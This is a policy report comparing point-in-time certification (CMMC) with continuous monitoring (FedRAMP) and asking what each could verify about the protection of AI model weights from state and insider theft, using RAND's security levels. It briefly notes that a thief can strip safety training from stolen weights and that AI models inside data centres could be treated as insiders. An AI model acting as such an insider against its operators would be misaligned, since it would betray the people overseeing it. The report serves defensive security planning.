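# Point-in-time security assessment versus continuous monitoring in certification regimes, and what each could verify about AI model weights

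## Security certification and the theft of model weights

A security certification regime requires an organisation to show an outside party that it protects information to an agreed standard, usually before a customer will hand that information over. Governments run some of the best-known regimes. The US Department of Defense certifies its contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that federal agencies use.

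A security certification regime consists of requirements, verification and enforcement. The requirements set out controls, which are safeguards such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) or regular review of access logs. Verification checks whether the organisation has those controls. It may rely on the organisation's own statement, a visit from an accredited independent assessor, or data that the organisation keeps sending in. Enforcement is what happens to an organisation that fails, such as the loss of a contract or certificate.

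Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want the weights of AI developers' most capable models. A government could in principle use a certificate as evidence that those weights are safe. The certificate's value would depend mainly on how the certification regime verifies security, either by inspecting at intervals or by monitoring continuously.

### Inspection at intervals and continuous monitoring

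A point-in-time assessment establishes whether controls were in place on the days the assessor looked. The assessor reads policies, interviews staff, examines how machines are set up and tests a sample of them. US federal policy formalizes this in Circular A-130, the general rulebook for managing government information, which the White House reissued in 2016. Before a system goes into operation, it undergoes a "zero-base review", an initial assessment of every control in its security plan, and a senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

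Continuous monitoring means repeatedly collecting and reviewing security evidence between point-in-time assessments. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla et al., 2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard definition, "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. Circular A-130 uses the same wording but adds "incidents" to the list.

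The word "continuous" is a little misleading. Dempsey and colleagues explain in a footnote that it means often enough to support decisions about risk, and that data is collected at discrete intervals, however frequent. A monthly scan can therefore qualify. In practice, a continuous regime is a long series of small point-in-time checks, many of them automated. It differs from a periodic inspection in how often the checks happen, how much they cover and who carries them out.

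Federal agencies have been moving toward continuous monitoring for more than a decade. *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), required each agency to write a monitoring strategy and set up a programme to carry it out. *Ongoing Authorization (OA)*, a page from the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency (CMS), describes a programme that replaces point-in-time approvals with continuous ones. CMS last reviewed the page in October 2026.

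The value of continuous monitoring depends heavily on what is monitored. TaoSecurity's *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* (2009), a practitioner's blog post, reviewed a NIST list of the elements of an effective monitoring programme: configuration management, analysis of the security impact of changes, assessment of selected controls, status reports to officials and the involvement of those officials. The post criticised the list because none of these elements involves looking for an attacker. That objection still has some force. NIST's 2011 definition mentions threats, and the guidance around it calls for organisations to understand threat activity, but the organisation-wide activities that Dempsey and colleagues carry over from earlier NIST guidance are monitoring for effectiveness, changes and compliance.

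Posture monitoring checks whether controls are configured and working, while intrusion detection watches activity for signs of an attacker or a malicious insider. Official vocabulary blurs the distinction. NIST's glossary entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* also includes a definition about tracking the actions of people suspected of misusing a system, which is much closer to intrusion detection. When a regime requires "continuous monitoring", readers have to check its detailed requirements to learn which of the two it means.

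### What "verified" can mean

Someone who says that an organisation's security is "verified" may be making any of these claims:

- The controls exist.
- The controls work.
- No attacker has succeeded.

Dempsey and colleagues quote NIST's test of whether a control is effective, which is that it be "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome" in meeting the system's security requirements. The test covers whether the control exists and works, but not whether anyone has already broken into the system.

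An assessor can correctly find that a security control exists, without anyone having lied, even though the control does not work and the model has been stolen. Suppose a standard requires an AI developer's staff to review the record of who has accessed the servers that hold the model. The assessor asks for the policy, sees the logging system running and finds a signed review for each of the past 52 weeks. But in the spring a research team copied the model to a second cluster of machines, which nobody connected to the logging system, and the reviewer has been signing off an incomplete record since then. In June an intruder found the second cluster and copied the model from there.

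Connecting the forgotten cluster would repair the control but would not show whether a theft had taken place. An intruder with an engineer's stolen credentials produces log entries that look like the engineer's, and one who can edit the logs may leave no entries at all. A developer with very poor controls, on the other hand, may have lost nothing because nobody has tried to steal from it yet. A claim that no attacker has succeeded rests on the absence of a detected theft, so it is only as reliable as the developer's means of detecting one.

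Moving from periodic to continuous checks, even with an automated checklist that runs every hour, does not by itself let a regime claim more than that controls exist. When the revised Circular A-130 came out, Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* included a warning that the process would remain a checklist exercise if auditors kept demanding every item in NIST's control catalogue.

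### What a thief gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The most detailed public study of how to protect them is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, need terabytes of storage, and it cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, which may be inferable from the weights.

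The developer also loses control of how people use the model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on defences against state attackers, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer adds before release. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that when companies deliberately publish weights, people who run the model on their own machines are harder to monitor than people who use it through the developer's service. The same must hold for a stolen copy. NTIA's example of deliberate release was Mixtral, which Mistral distributed over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed without a central controller who could recall the file.

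A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of model weights. A company that loses a customer database can cancel card numbers, reset passwords and warn the people affected, although some records, such as medical files, stay exposed. A thief who takes a tenth of the records also gets only about a tenth of what the database holds, whereas a complete set of weights is a working product. Because the original weights stay in place, the developer may not notice the theft. This matters to a certifier because late discovery is less useful for weights than for records. Learning in December about a June breach may still help a company limit the damage from stolen records, but a developer whose weights were stolen mostly learns that the damage is done.

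Weights are in one respect easier to guard than the research know-how behind a model. They are large files, and most people who use them at work never need to read them in full. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts them with this know-how, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

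### RAND's attackers, routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the security system altogether
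- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND stresses that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

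The study sorts attackers into five "operational capacities" and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) for systems that can withstand each one. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The 2024 edition set out these definitions in figures, and RAND reprinted them in July 2026.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough upper scale of one operation | Some of the monitoring and testing added |
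|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access log, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Logging of all sensitive interactions, tracking of weight copies, external reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Manual monitoring, automated anomaly detection, insider threat programme, ongoing penetration testing |
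| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Logs protected in hardware, attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus decades of prepared access | Supervised access for everyone, active search for unknown vulnerabilities |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND had experts score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with SL1 protections. RAND generally introduces a measure against a vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. The scores are rounded summaries of opinion. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about defence against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough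 against anyone, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

RAND also says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. To certify a developer at SL4, an assessor would first have to turn short descriptions such as "comprehensive anomaly detection" into something testable. The benchmarks include existing regimes as single entries in long lists. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for contractors (SP 800-171) and, for the future, the highest level of CMMC; SL4 includes FedRAMP's High standard; SL5 includes protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence. On this reading, a CMMC or FedRAMP certificate covers some of the protection needed against the corresponding attackers, but far from all of it.

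### State attackers and insiders

A capable state differs from other attackers in its persistence and ability to adapt. It can keep a team on one target for years, study that target's defences, build tools to suit, and try another route if one closes. It is likely to hold several zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor and therefore unfixed. RAND warns against judging the danger by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch, because states reuse tools and infrastructure across many operations and the extra cost of one more target is small. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A state can also read any published list of controls and look for whatever it leaves out.

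An insider is someone whose job already gives them access, such as a researcher, an administrator or a contractor. Insiders usually have far less money and skill than an outside hacking group, but they need less because they are already past most of the defences. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. But the SL2 threat model leaves them out, so a developer could meet every SL2 measure and still be exposed to theft by disgruntled staff.

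The two threats also combine when a state recruits an employee, because the state adds its own resources to the employee's access. RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. Thiergart would also treat the AI models inside a data centre as a new type of insider.

### The public record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's closely held weights. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Thiergart mentions an insider theft at Google, a company with a strong security reputation, in which an engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design, but not model weights.

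The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence of safety. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also says that most advanced persistent threats, attackers who stay inside a network long-term, go undiscovered for years. It cites a study of zero-day vulnerabilities for this, which is not quite the same thing, but it still seems clear that a count of known thefts will be too low.

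There is even less evidence about how well developers protect their weights. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that the estimate was her own and that none of this was publicly stated. The estimate is also more than a year and a half old, and she leads an effort to make SL5 available to American developers, so she has reason to stress the gap. No independent assessor appears to have published a finding that any developer meets a given RAND level. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, because some of the necessary equipment still had to be developed and the work would probably need help from the national security agencies.

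## How the Pentagon's three-year contractor assessment works

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, and many keep sensitive government information on their own computers, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For years the department mostly relied on those companies' own statements that they met its security requirements. It announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from this "self-attestation" model, according to the programme's final rule (Department of Defense, 2024).

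CMMC has three levels, based on how sensitive the information is. Level 1 covers routine contract information, and companies assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI). This is unclassified information that the government creates or holds, or that a company creates for it, and that law or policy protects. An engineering drawing of a missile part is a typical example. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and a company that handles defence-related CUI needs an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical CUI.

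On 13 July 2026 the department (now also called the Department of War) suspended the phase of the rollout that would have made outside assessment a routine condition of winning a contract. The procedure remains in the rule, and some companies still go through it voluntarily.

### Drawing the boundary

Before an assessor arrives, the company decides which of its systems the assessment will cover. The scope has to include every system that processes, stores or transmits CUI, and the equipment that protects those systems, such as firewalls and log servers. A company can keep the scope small by confining its CUI to a separate part of the network. It describes the scope in a system security plan, which also explains how the company meets each requirement. The assessor can challenge the scope, but has only a short visit to find CUI that the company forgot or left out.

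The definition of CUI also limits what anyone could learn about AI models from an existing certificate. It excludes information on a company's own systems that the company neither received from the government nor created for it, which would normally include the weights of a model trained for commercial use. An AI developer with a defence contract could therefore hold a valid Level 2 certificate even if no assessor had ever examined the servers that store its weights. To use the procedure for weights, a government would have to write a new scoping rule that names them.

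### From 110 requirements to a score

The 110 requirements come from NIST's SP 800-171, Revision 2. A companion guide, SP 800-171A, breaks them down into 320 assessment objectives, each of which is a statement that the assessor finds to be true or false. The requirement for multifactor authentication, for example, has four:

- the company has identified its privileged accounts, meaning those with administrator powers
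- multifactor authentication is in place when someone uses a privileged account directly at the machine
- it is in place when someone uses a privileged account over the network
- it is in place when someone uses an ordinary account over the network

The company meets the requirement only if all four are true. The assessor can "examine" documents, settings and logs, "interview" staff or "test" a safeguard, for example by attempting to log in without the second factor. NIST's guide doesn't require assessors to use all three methods on every objective, and testing a safeguard doesn't mean trying to break in. An assessor who confirms all 320 objectives has good evidence that the controls exist and some evidence that they work, but has not searched for intruders.

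The company starts at 110 points and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it fails, depending on how much the failure matters. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203. A company without a system security plan gets no score.

A company that meets all 110 requirements receives final status. One that scores at least 80 percent, or 88 points, can receive conditional status and win contracts with it, but only if the rule allows it to postpone the requirements it hasn't met. With narrow exceptions, only one-point requirements can be postponed, so a company can't postpone multifactor authentication, which is worth more. A company with conditional status has 180 days to close its gaps, and a second assessment, called the closeout, must confirm that they are closed. Otherwise the conditional status expires.

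Final status lasts three years, counted from the date of the conditional status if there was one. After each assessment and every year after that, a senior official must sign an affirmation that the company still meets the requirements. If the official doesn't sign, the status lapses.

### What Level 3 adds

Level 3 is for companies whose CUI is likely to attract the most capable attackers. They must first obtain final Level 2 status for the same systems from an independent assessor. Government assessors from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) then check the additional requirements. DIBCAC is part of the agency that manages the department's contracts.

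The 24 additional requirements come from SP 800-172, a NIST publication with 35 requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats. They include penetration tests at least once a year, a 24-hour security operations centre, and "threat hunting" (searching the network for intruders who have set off no alarm). Level 3 is much closer than Level 2 to what an AI developer would need, although RAND places it at SL3, below the levels meant for state attackers. As at Level 2, the outside checks happen every three years. DIBCAC conducts them, and the company affirms its own compliance in between.

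### One contractor over 36 months

Suppose a machine shop with 60 employees makes missile parts and hires an independent assessor for Level 2. The table shows the shop's first full cycle under the rule. The visit lengths are assumptions, since they vary with company size.

| Month | What happens | Does an outsider look? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assessment; the shop scores 98 and receives conditional status; an official signs an affirmation | Yes, for five days |
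| 5 | Closeout assessment of the 12 open requirements; final status and a new affirmation | Yes, for one day |
| 8 | The shop's only security administrator leaves | No |
| 17 | Annual affirmation | No |
| 29 | Annual affirmation | No |
| 36 | Status expires; the shop needs a new assessment | Yes |

An outside assessor assesses the contractor on six of the almost 1,100 days between the start of the cycle and the renewal, and one of those days covers only the gaps left over from the first visit. No outside assessment is required in the last 31 months, so an intruder who came and left during that time would not be present for any visit.

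Between assessments, SP 800-171 still requires the contractor to monitor its controls "on an ongoing basis" (posture monitoring) and to watch its systems and network traffic for signs of attack (intrusion detection). The acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025) uses stronger wording, calling the signed statements affirmations of "continuous compliance". Subcontractors must submit them too.

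But outsiders verify this continuous duty only at intervals. At month 0 the assessor sees that the shop has monitoring software and that the administrator reads the alerts. After month 8 the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody opens. The shop is now in breach of the standard, and the department has no routine way to find out because it receives no logs or scan results from the shop. Contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but a shop that has stopped reading its alerts is unlikely to notice many incidents. At month 17 the official asks whether anything has changed, is told that everything is fine, and signs.

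### What a false affirmation risks

The official in this example may have exposed the shop to liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the damages plus a penalty for each claim. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained that "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and "reckless disregard" of whether a statement is true, as well as deliberate lying. An official who signs every year without checking could meet that definition.

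The largest cybersecurity settlement under the Act so far came in November 2026, when the defence and aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) describes allegations that the companies kept defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard, and that they had no proper system security plans. Their own consultants had told them that dozens of controls were missing. With valid plans, they would have scored −59 and 21.

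The government learned of this from ILC's former director of security, who said he had first raised the problem inside the company. He will receive $2.35 million of the settlement. Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and whistleblowers started 11 of them. A $5 million settlement with Johnson Controls followed ten days after the ILC announcement. It resulted from lawsuits by two more whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026).

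So the affirmation does have force between assessments, but much of it depends on employees who know the affirmation is false and are willing to say so. A company can also get into trouble for letting an old statement stand. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* describes the contractor MORSECORP's $4.6 million settlement in March 2025 as the first based on a failure to re-evaluate and promptly update a self-assessment score.

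The False Claims Act punishes misleading statements even if nothing was stolen. National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act* notes, in discussing a September 2026 settlement with Honeywell Aerospace, that a company can face liability even when the government alleges no breach. This helps keep companies honest about their controls, but it does little about a company whose official sincerely and reasonably believes its systems are secure while an intruder is inside them.

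### The evidence against relying on self-assessment

CMMC grew partly out of a 2019 audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General (DODIG-2019-105). According to GAO, the audit found that companies did not consistently implement the requirements for protecting CUI. The auditors looked at only about ten contractors and did not choose them at random, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of the industry fell short. But the weaknesses they found were basic, including missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords and known vulnerabilities left unfixed. They also found that contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding it a contract.

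Later government checks found that some scores were very inaccurate. The most striking public example is LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor that worked for the Navy. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reported that the company gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. DIBCAC assessed it in 2024 and scored it at −170. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, again without any finding of liability.

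The two scores are more than two years apart, so some of the gap could reflect a real decline. That seems unlikely to explain much of it, because the allegations in the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* run from May 2021, before the company submitted its perfect score, to March 2025. If LOGZONE had been guarding model weights, its customer would have relied on a false score for more than two years before an outsider checked it.

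Self-reported scores can be badly wrong, as in the LOGZONE and ILC cases, but we can't tell from settlements how often this happens because they tend to involve the worst cases. Government checks were rare. DIBCAC had assessed 357 organisations by the time of the 2024 rule, while about 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

Outside assessors also call for some caution. The company chooses and pays its own assessor, which gives the assessor an incentive to be lenient. Assessor bodies must pass a Level 2 assessment by DIBCAC before they can start work, but a further Inspector General audit found weaknesses in how the programme authorised them. The law firm Wiley reported in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* that the auditors recommended a reauthorisation process with ongoing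 checks on whether assessor bodies still comply. The programme's supervision of assessors, like its supervision of contractors, had relied too little on ongoing checks.

The case for using outside assessment to check whether controls exist is still fairly strong. The case that certified companies lose less information is weaker, because none of these audits and settlements compares theft from certified companies with theft from companies that assessed themselves.

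### Costs and the shortage of assessors

Estimates of what CMMC costs differ enormously, partly because they cover different things. The department's own estimates, which GAO cites, range from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment, and they exclude the work of meeting the requirements. The head of SmartCert, a company with five employees, told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that the company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The federal Small Business Administration put compliance costs at close to $600,000 for some individual businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gave an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses as a whole.

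The supply of assessors was a separate problem. GAO found that the programme had 92 authorised assessor bodies and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Another 14 organisations had passed their own assessment but were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. If 80,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, each of the 92 bodies would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day. Each certified assessor would have to complete about 42 a year, even if each assessment needed only one assessor.

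The department planned to phase the requirements in over three years, so it did not need all of that capacity at once. GAO criticised the department for not working out what to do if the capacity never appeared. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers. GAO replied that waivers would leave the shortage in place and, if used often enough, could undermine the purpose of the programme. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to identify such outside risks and plan for them.

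This arithmetic matters less for AI developers, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A government could afford to send a large team to each of them every year, or to station assessors there permanently. It would struggle to find people able to assess defences against state attackers, whereas CMMC lacked enough people to check ordinary controls.

### The suspension of July 2026

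CMMC's first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second was due to start a year later and introduce mandatory outside assessments, but the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended it four months before it was to begin. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that she also set up a CMMC Reform Task Force, with 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures".

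Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, submit their self-assessment scores, report incidents and sign annual affirmations. The department can still send its own assessors to selected companies.

Lawyers disagreed at first about whether the department could still demand an outside assessment in particular cases. Holland & Knight thought it could, under the rules of the first phase. Squire Patton Boggs told clients in *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II* that programme offices could not. A department memo of 3 September seems to have largely settled the matter. According to MeriTalk, it directed contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessment and keep those for self-assessment.

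The task force asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported Davies's remarks on them at a conference on 9 September. Davies said that more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some degree of reform. She also criticised the whole approach of point-in-time assessment, saying "Compliance doesn't equal security." She said the department wanted something continuous that kept pace with the threat.

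In late October Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems. At the November hearing, SmartCert's chief executive said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI was the best way to reduce the number of companies that bear the costs. Officials and large contractors often mark too much information as CUI, or mark it inconsistently, so small suppliers have to secure whole sets of documents because of a few pages. As of December 2026 the suspension appears to remain in force, and the department doesn't seem to have announced a new system of outside verification.

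Many companies are still pursuing certification despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 10.6% of subcontractors said that the large contractors they work for had paused their own CMMC requirements. Redspin has an interest in these results, but large contractors would plausibly keep asking for certificates, since they also depend on their suppliers' security.

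### Was the suspension justified?

Davies's main argument in July was that the programme drove small companies away from defence work. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes her as saying it created "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens". If a specialist supplier leaves, the department loses a source of parts and may struggle to replace it. The shortage of assessors strengthens her case, because a company that met every requirement could still have lost a contract while waiting for an assessor to confirm it. Davies also objected that CMMC protects data but does nothing to make a factory's production machinery harder to disrupt.

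The cost argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the department has required contractors to apply the 110 requirements since 2016, long before CMMC existed. A company that must spend a lot on fixes before its first outside assessment may simply be paying for controls it should already have had. The suspension lawfully saves companies only the assessor's fee and the cost of preparing for the visit. If they save much more than that, some of the saving must come from leaving requirements unmet.

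According to Davies, the assessors objected that the department would no longer be able to prove that contractors follow federal policy. She conceded that this was "still something that we need to resolve". The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits CMMC assessors, denied that the programme was bureaucratic, calling it market-based and industry-led, but supported cutting duplicate paperwork. Both the Cyber AB and the assessors have a stake in the outcome, but the LOGZONE and ILC cases give the assessors' concern some independent support. Holland & Knight adds that companies now lack an outside assessor's record to cite if they are later accused of a false affirmation, so the suspension may increase their legal risk.

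Davies's criticism of point-in-time assessment is accurate, but it doesn't support the arrangement that replaced Phase II. A Level 2 self-assessment is also a point-in-time assessment, which the company does itself once every three years, with annual affirmations in between. For now, the department has less outside verification than it would have had under Phase II, and no more continuous monitoring.

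Some proposals would reduce costs while keeping some outside checks. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* recommends requiring independent verification only for the information whose loss would do the most damage, and giving more weight to demonstrations that controls work than to documents. It also recommends accepting evidence from existing certificates and commercial monitoring services. This seems sensible, even though Redspin is an assessor firm, and frontier model weights would clearly belong in the tier that requires independent verification.

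PubKGroup's *CMMC Official Backs Light-touch Option for Continuous Monitoring of Defense Contractors' Cybersecurity* reports that, in the programme's early years, CMMC's accreditation body was looking for an outside partner to monitor contractors continuously between their three-yearly certifications. The body's official sympathised with companies that wanted a light touch. The 2024 rule instead relies on contractors to monitor themselves between assessments and sign the affirmation.

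## How FedRAMP monitors cloud providers after certification

Between CMMC assessments, the Pentagon receives little from a contractor beyond a signed statement each year. FedRAMP requires much more from cloud providers. Under rules it is phasing in, a provider must keep checking its own systems, report to its government customers every month, and give them a broader report every quarter.

FedRAMP certifies a service once, and many agencies then rely on the same evidence. Each agency still decides whether to accept the risk of using the service. The provider produces nearly all of the evidence, and an independent assessor periodically examines how it does so.

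### The older model

For most of FedRAMP's history, providers scanned their systems every month for known software flaws and gave agencies the results. They also kept a list of open weaknesses, called a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), with a date for fixing each one. The usual deadlines were 30 days for a high-risk flaw, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. Once a year an outside assessor re-examined part of the system.

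Large changes needed a separate procedure. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the provider first discussed a planned change with the agency official responsible for the system. Unless they agreed it was routine, the provider wrote a formal change request and began to engage an assessor.

FedRAMP has since criticised its own model, writing in *What's Changing in 2026* that for most people involved "continuous monitoring" had "unfortunately become synonymous with 'vulnerability scans'". These scans look mainly for flaws listed in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. They may miss a storage system that someone has accidentally opened to the internet, because the software is working as configured. They would also miss a former employee's account that is still active.

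### The 2026 rules and when they bind

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, and they took effect on 4 July. The rules replace most uses of "continuous monitoring" with "Ongoing Certification", meaning the duties a provider must keep performing to stay certified.

FedRAMP has two routes to certification. The older one, Rev5, uses NIST's catalogue of controls. The newer one, 20x, launched in 2025 and relies more on automated checks. The rules also sort services into four classes, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and Class A is for providers working towards a higher class.

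Each part of the rules has its own dates. In the table, the date in brackets is when the grace period for existing providers ends. "Next assessment" means the first independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027.

| Rules | New 20x providers | Existing 20x providers | New Rev5 providers | Existing Rev5 providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, rating and reporting weaknesses | 7 Dec 2026 | 7 Dec 2026 (7 Mar 2027) | 7 Dec 2026 | 7 Dec 2026 (7 Mar 2027) |
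| Quarterly reports and reviews | 4 July 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 (next assessment) | 1 Jan 2027 | 2 Apr 2027 (1 Oct 2027) |
| Notices of significant changes | 4 July 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 (next assessment) | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 (1 June 2027) |
| Independent assessment | 4 July 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 (next assessment) | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 (next assessment) |

Existing providers must follow the rules on weaknesses first because a directive from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, made those rules mandatory. Much of the rest of the new model is still voluntary for them in December 2026. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

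A provider that has not met the rules by the end of a grace period loses its certification, with public notice. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* rules out extensions, even for a provider that is making progress. It also rules out further punishment. The provider can regain its certification by showing that it now follows the rules.

### Key Security Indicators and persistent validation

A 20x provider works to a set of Key Security Indicators, each of which describes a security outcome that the provider has to achieve and keep checking. FedRAMP calls the checking "persistent validation". In a 2025 draft, *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, it proposed that providers write down the following for each indicator:

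- the goal, with clear criteria for passing and failing
- the systems or people that the check covers
- the automated and human checks, and how often each one runs

Suppose the goal is that no storage system holding government data accepts requests from the public internet. The provider writes a script that retrieves each storage system's settings from the cloud platform and records whether the system passes or fails. The script runs on a schedule, and failures go to the engineers like any other fault.

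According to the draft, making engineers wait for a separate part of their organisation to audit changes they have already made takes too long and costs too much. Engineers at a cloud company change things constantly, so a review months later may cover a system that has already changed again. Persistent validation is supposed to catch "drift", the gradual departure of a system from its intended settings. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) tells providers to treat a failure of the checking process as a weakness in its own right, so persistent validation would have helped the machine shop in the CMMC example, whose alerts went unread for more than two years.

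The required frequency depends on the class and the route. Many of the shortest cycles are only recommendations, which FedRAMP marks with "should" instead of "must."

| Duty | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate machines and software, 20x | Monthly (should) | Every 7 days (must) | Every 3 days (must) | Not yet set |
| Validate machines and software, Rev5 | None given | Monthly (should) | Monthly (must) | Monthly (must) |
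| Look for weaknesses in a sample of similar machines | Every 14 days (should) | Every 7 days (should) | Every 3 days (should) | Daily (should) |
| Look for weaknesses in everything likely to drift | Every 3 months (should) | Monthly (should) | Every 14 days (should) | Every 7 days (should) |
| Look for weaknesses in everything else | Every 6 months (should) | Every 6 months (should) | Monthly (should) | Monthly (should) |
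| Rate a weakness after finding it | Within 14 days (should) | Within 7 days (should) | Within 5 days (should) | Within 2 days (should) |

Providers must also check things that aren't machines, such as staff procedures, at least every three months.

RAND lists FedRAMP High among its SL4 measures. Providers in its successor, Class D, currently have to validate their machines only once a month, while 20x providers in the much less demanding Class B must do so every week. This is because 20x doesn't yet offer Class D, so Class D providers use Rev5. FedRAMP was still consulting on requirements for a 20x Class D pilot in October 2026.

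### Rating weaknesses and accepting them

FedRAMP now defines a weakness broadly enough to include outdated documentation as well as software flaws and bad settings. Providers must look for weaknesses with "appropriate techniques", and FedRAMP's examples include penetration tests, threat intelligence and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws).

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) then requires the provider to decide whether an attacker could probably exploit each weakness it has found, whether an attack could reach it from the internet, and how badly exploitation would affect government customers. The provider rates that effect from N0 (almost certainly no harm) to N5 (a debilitating effect on more than one agency).

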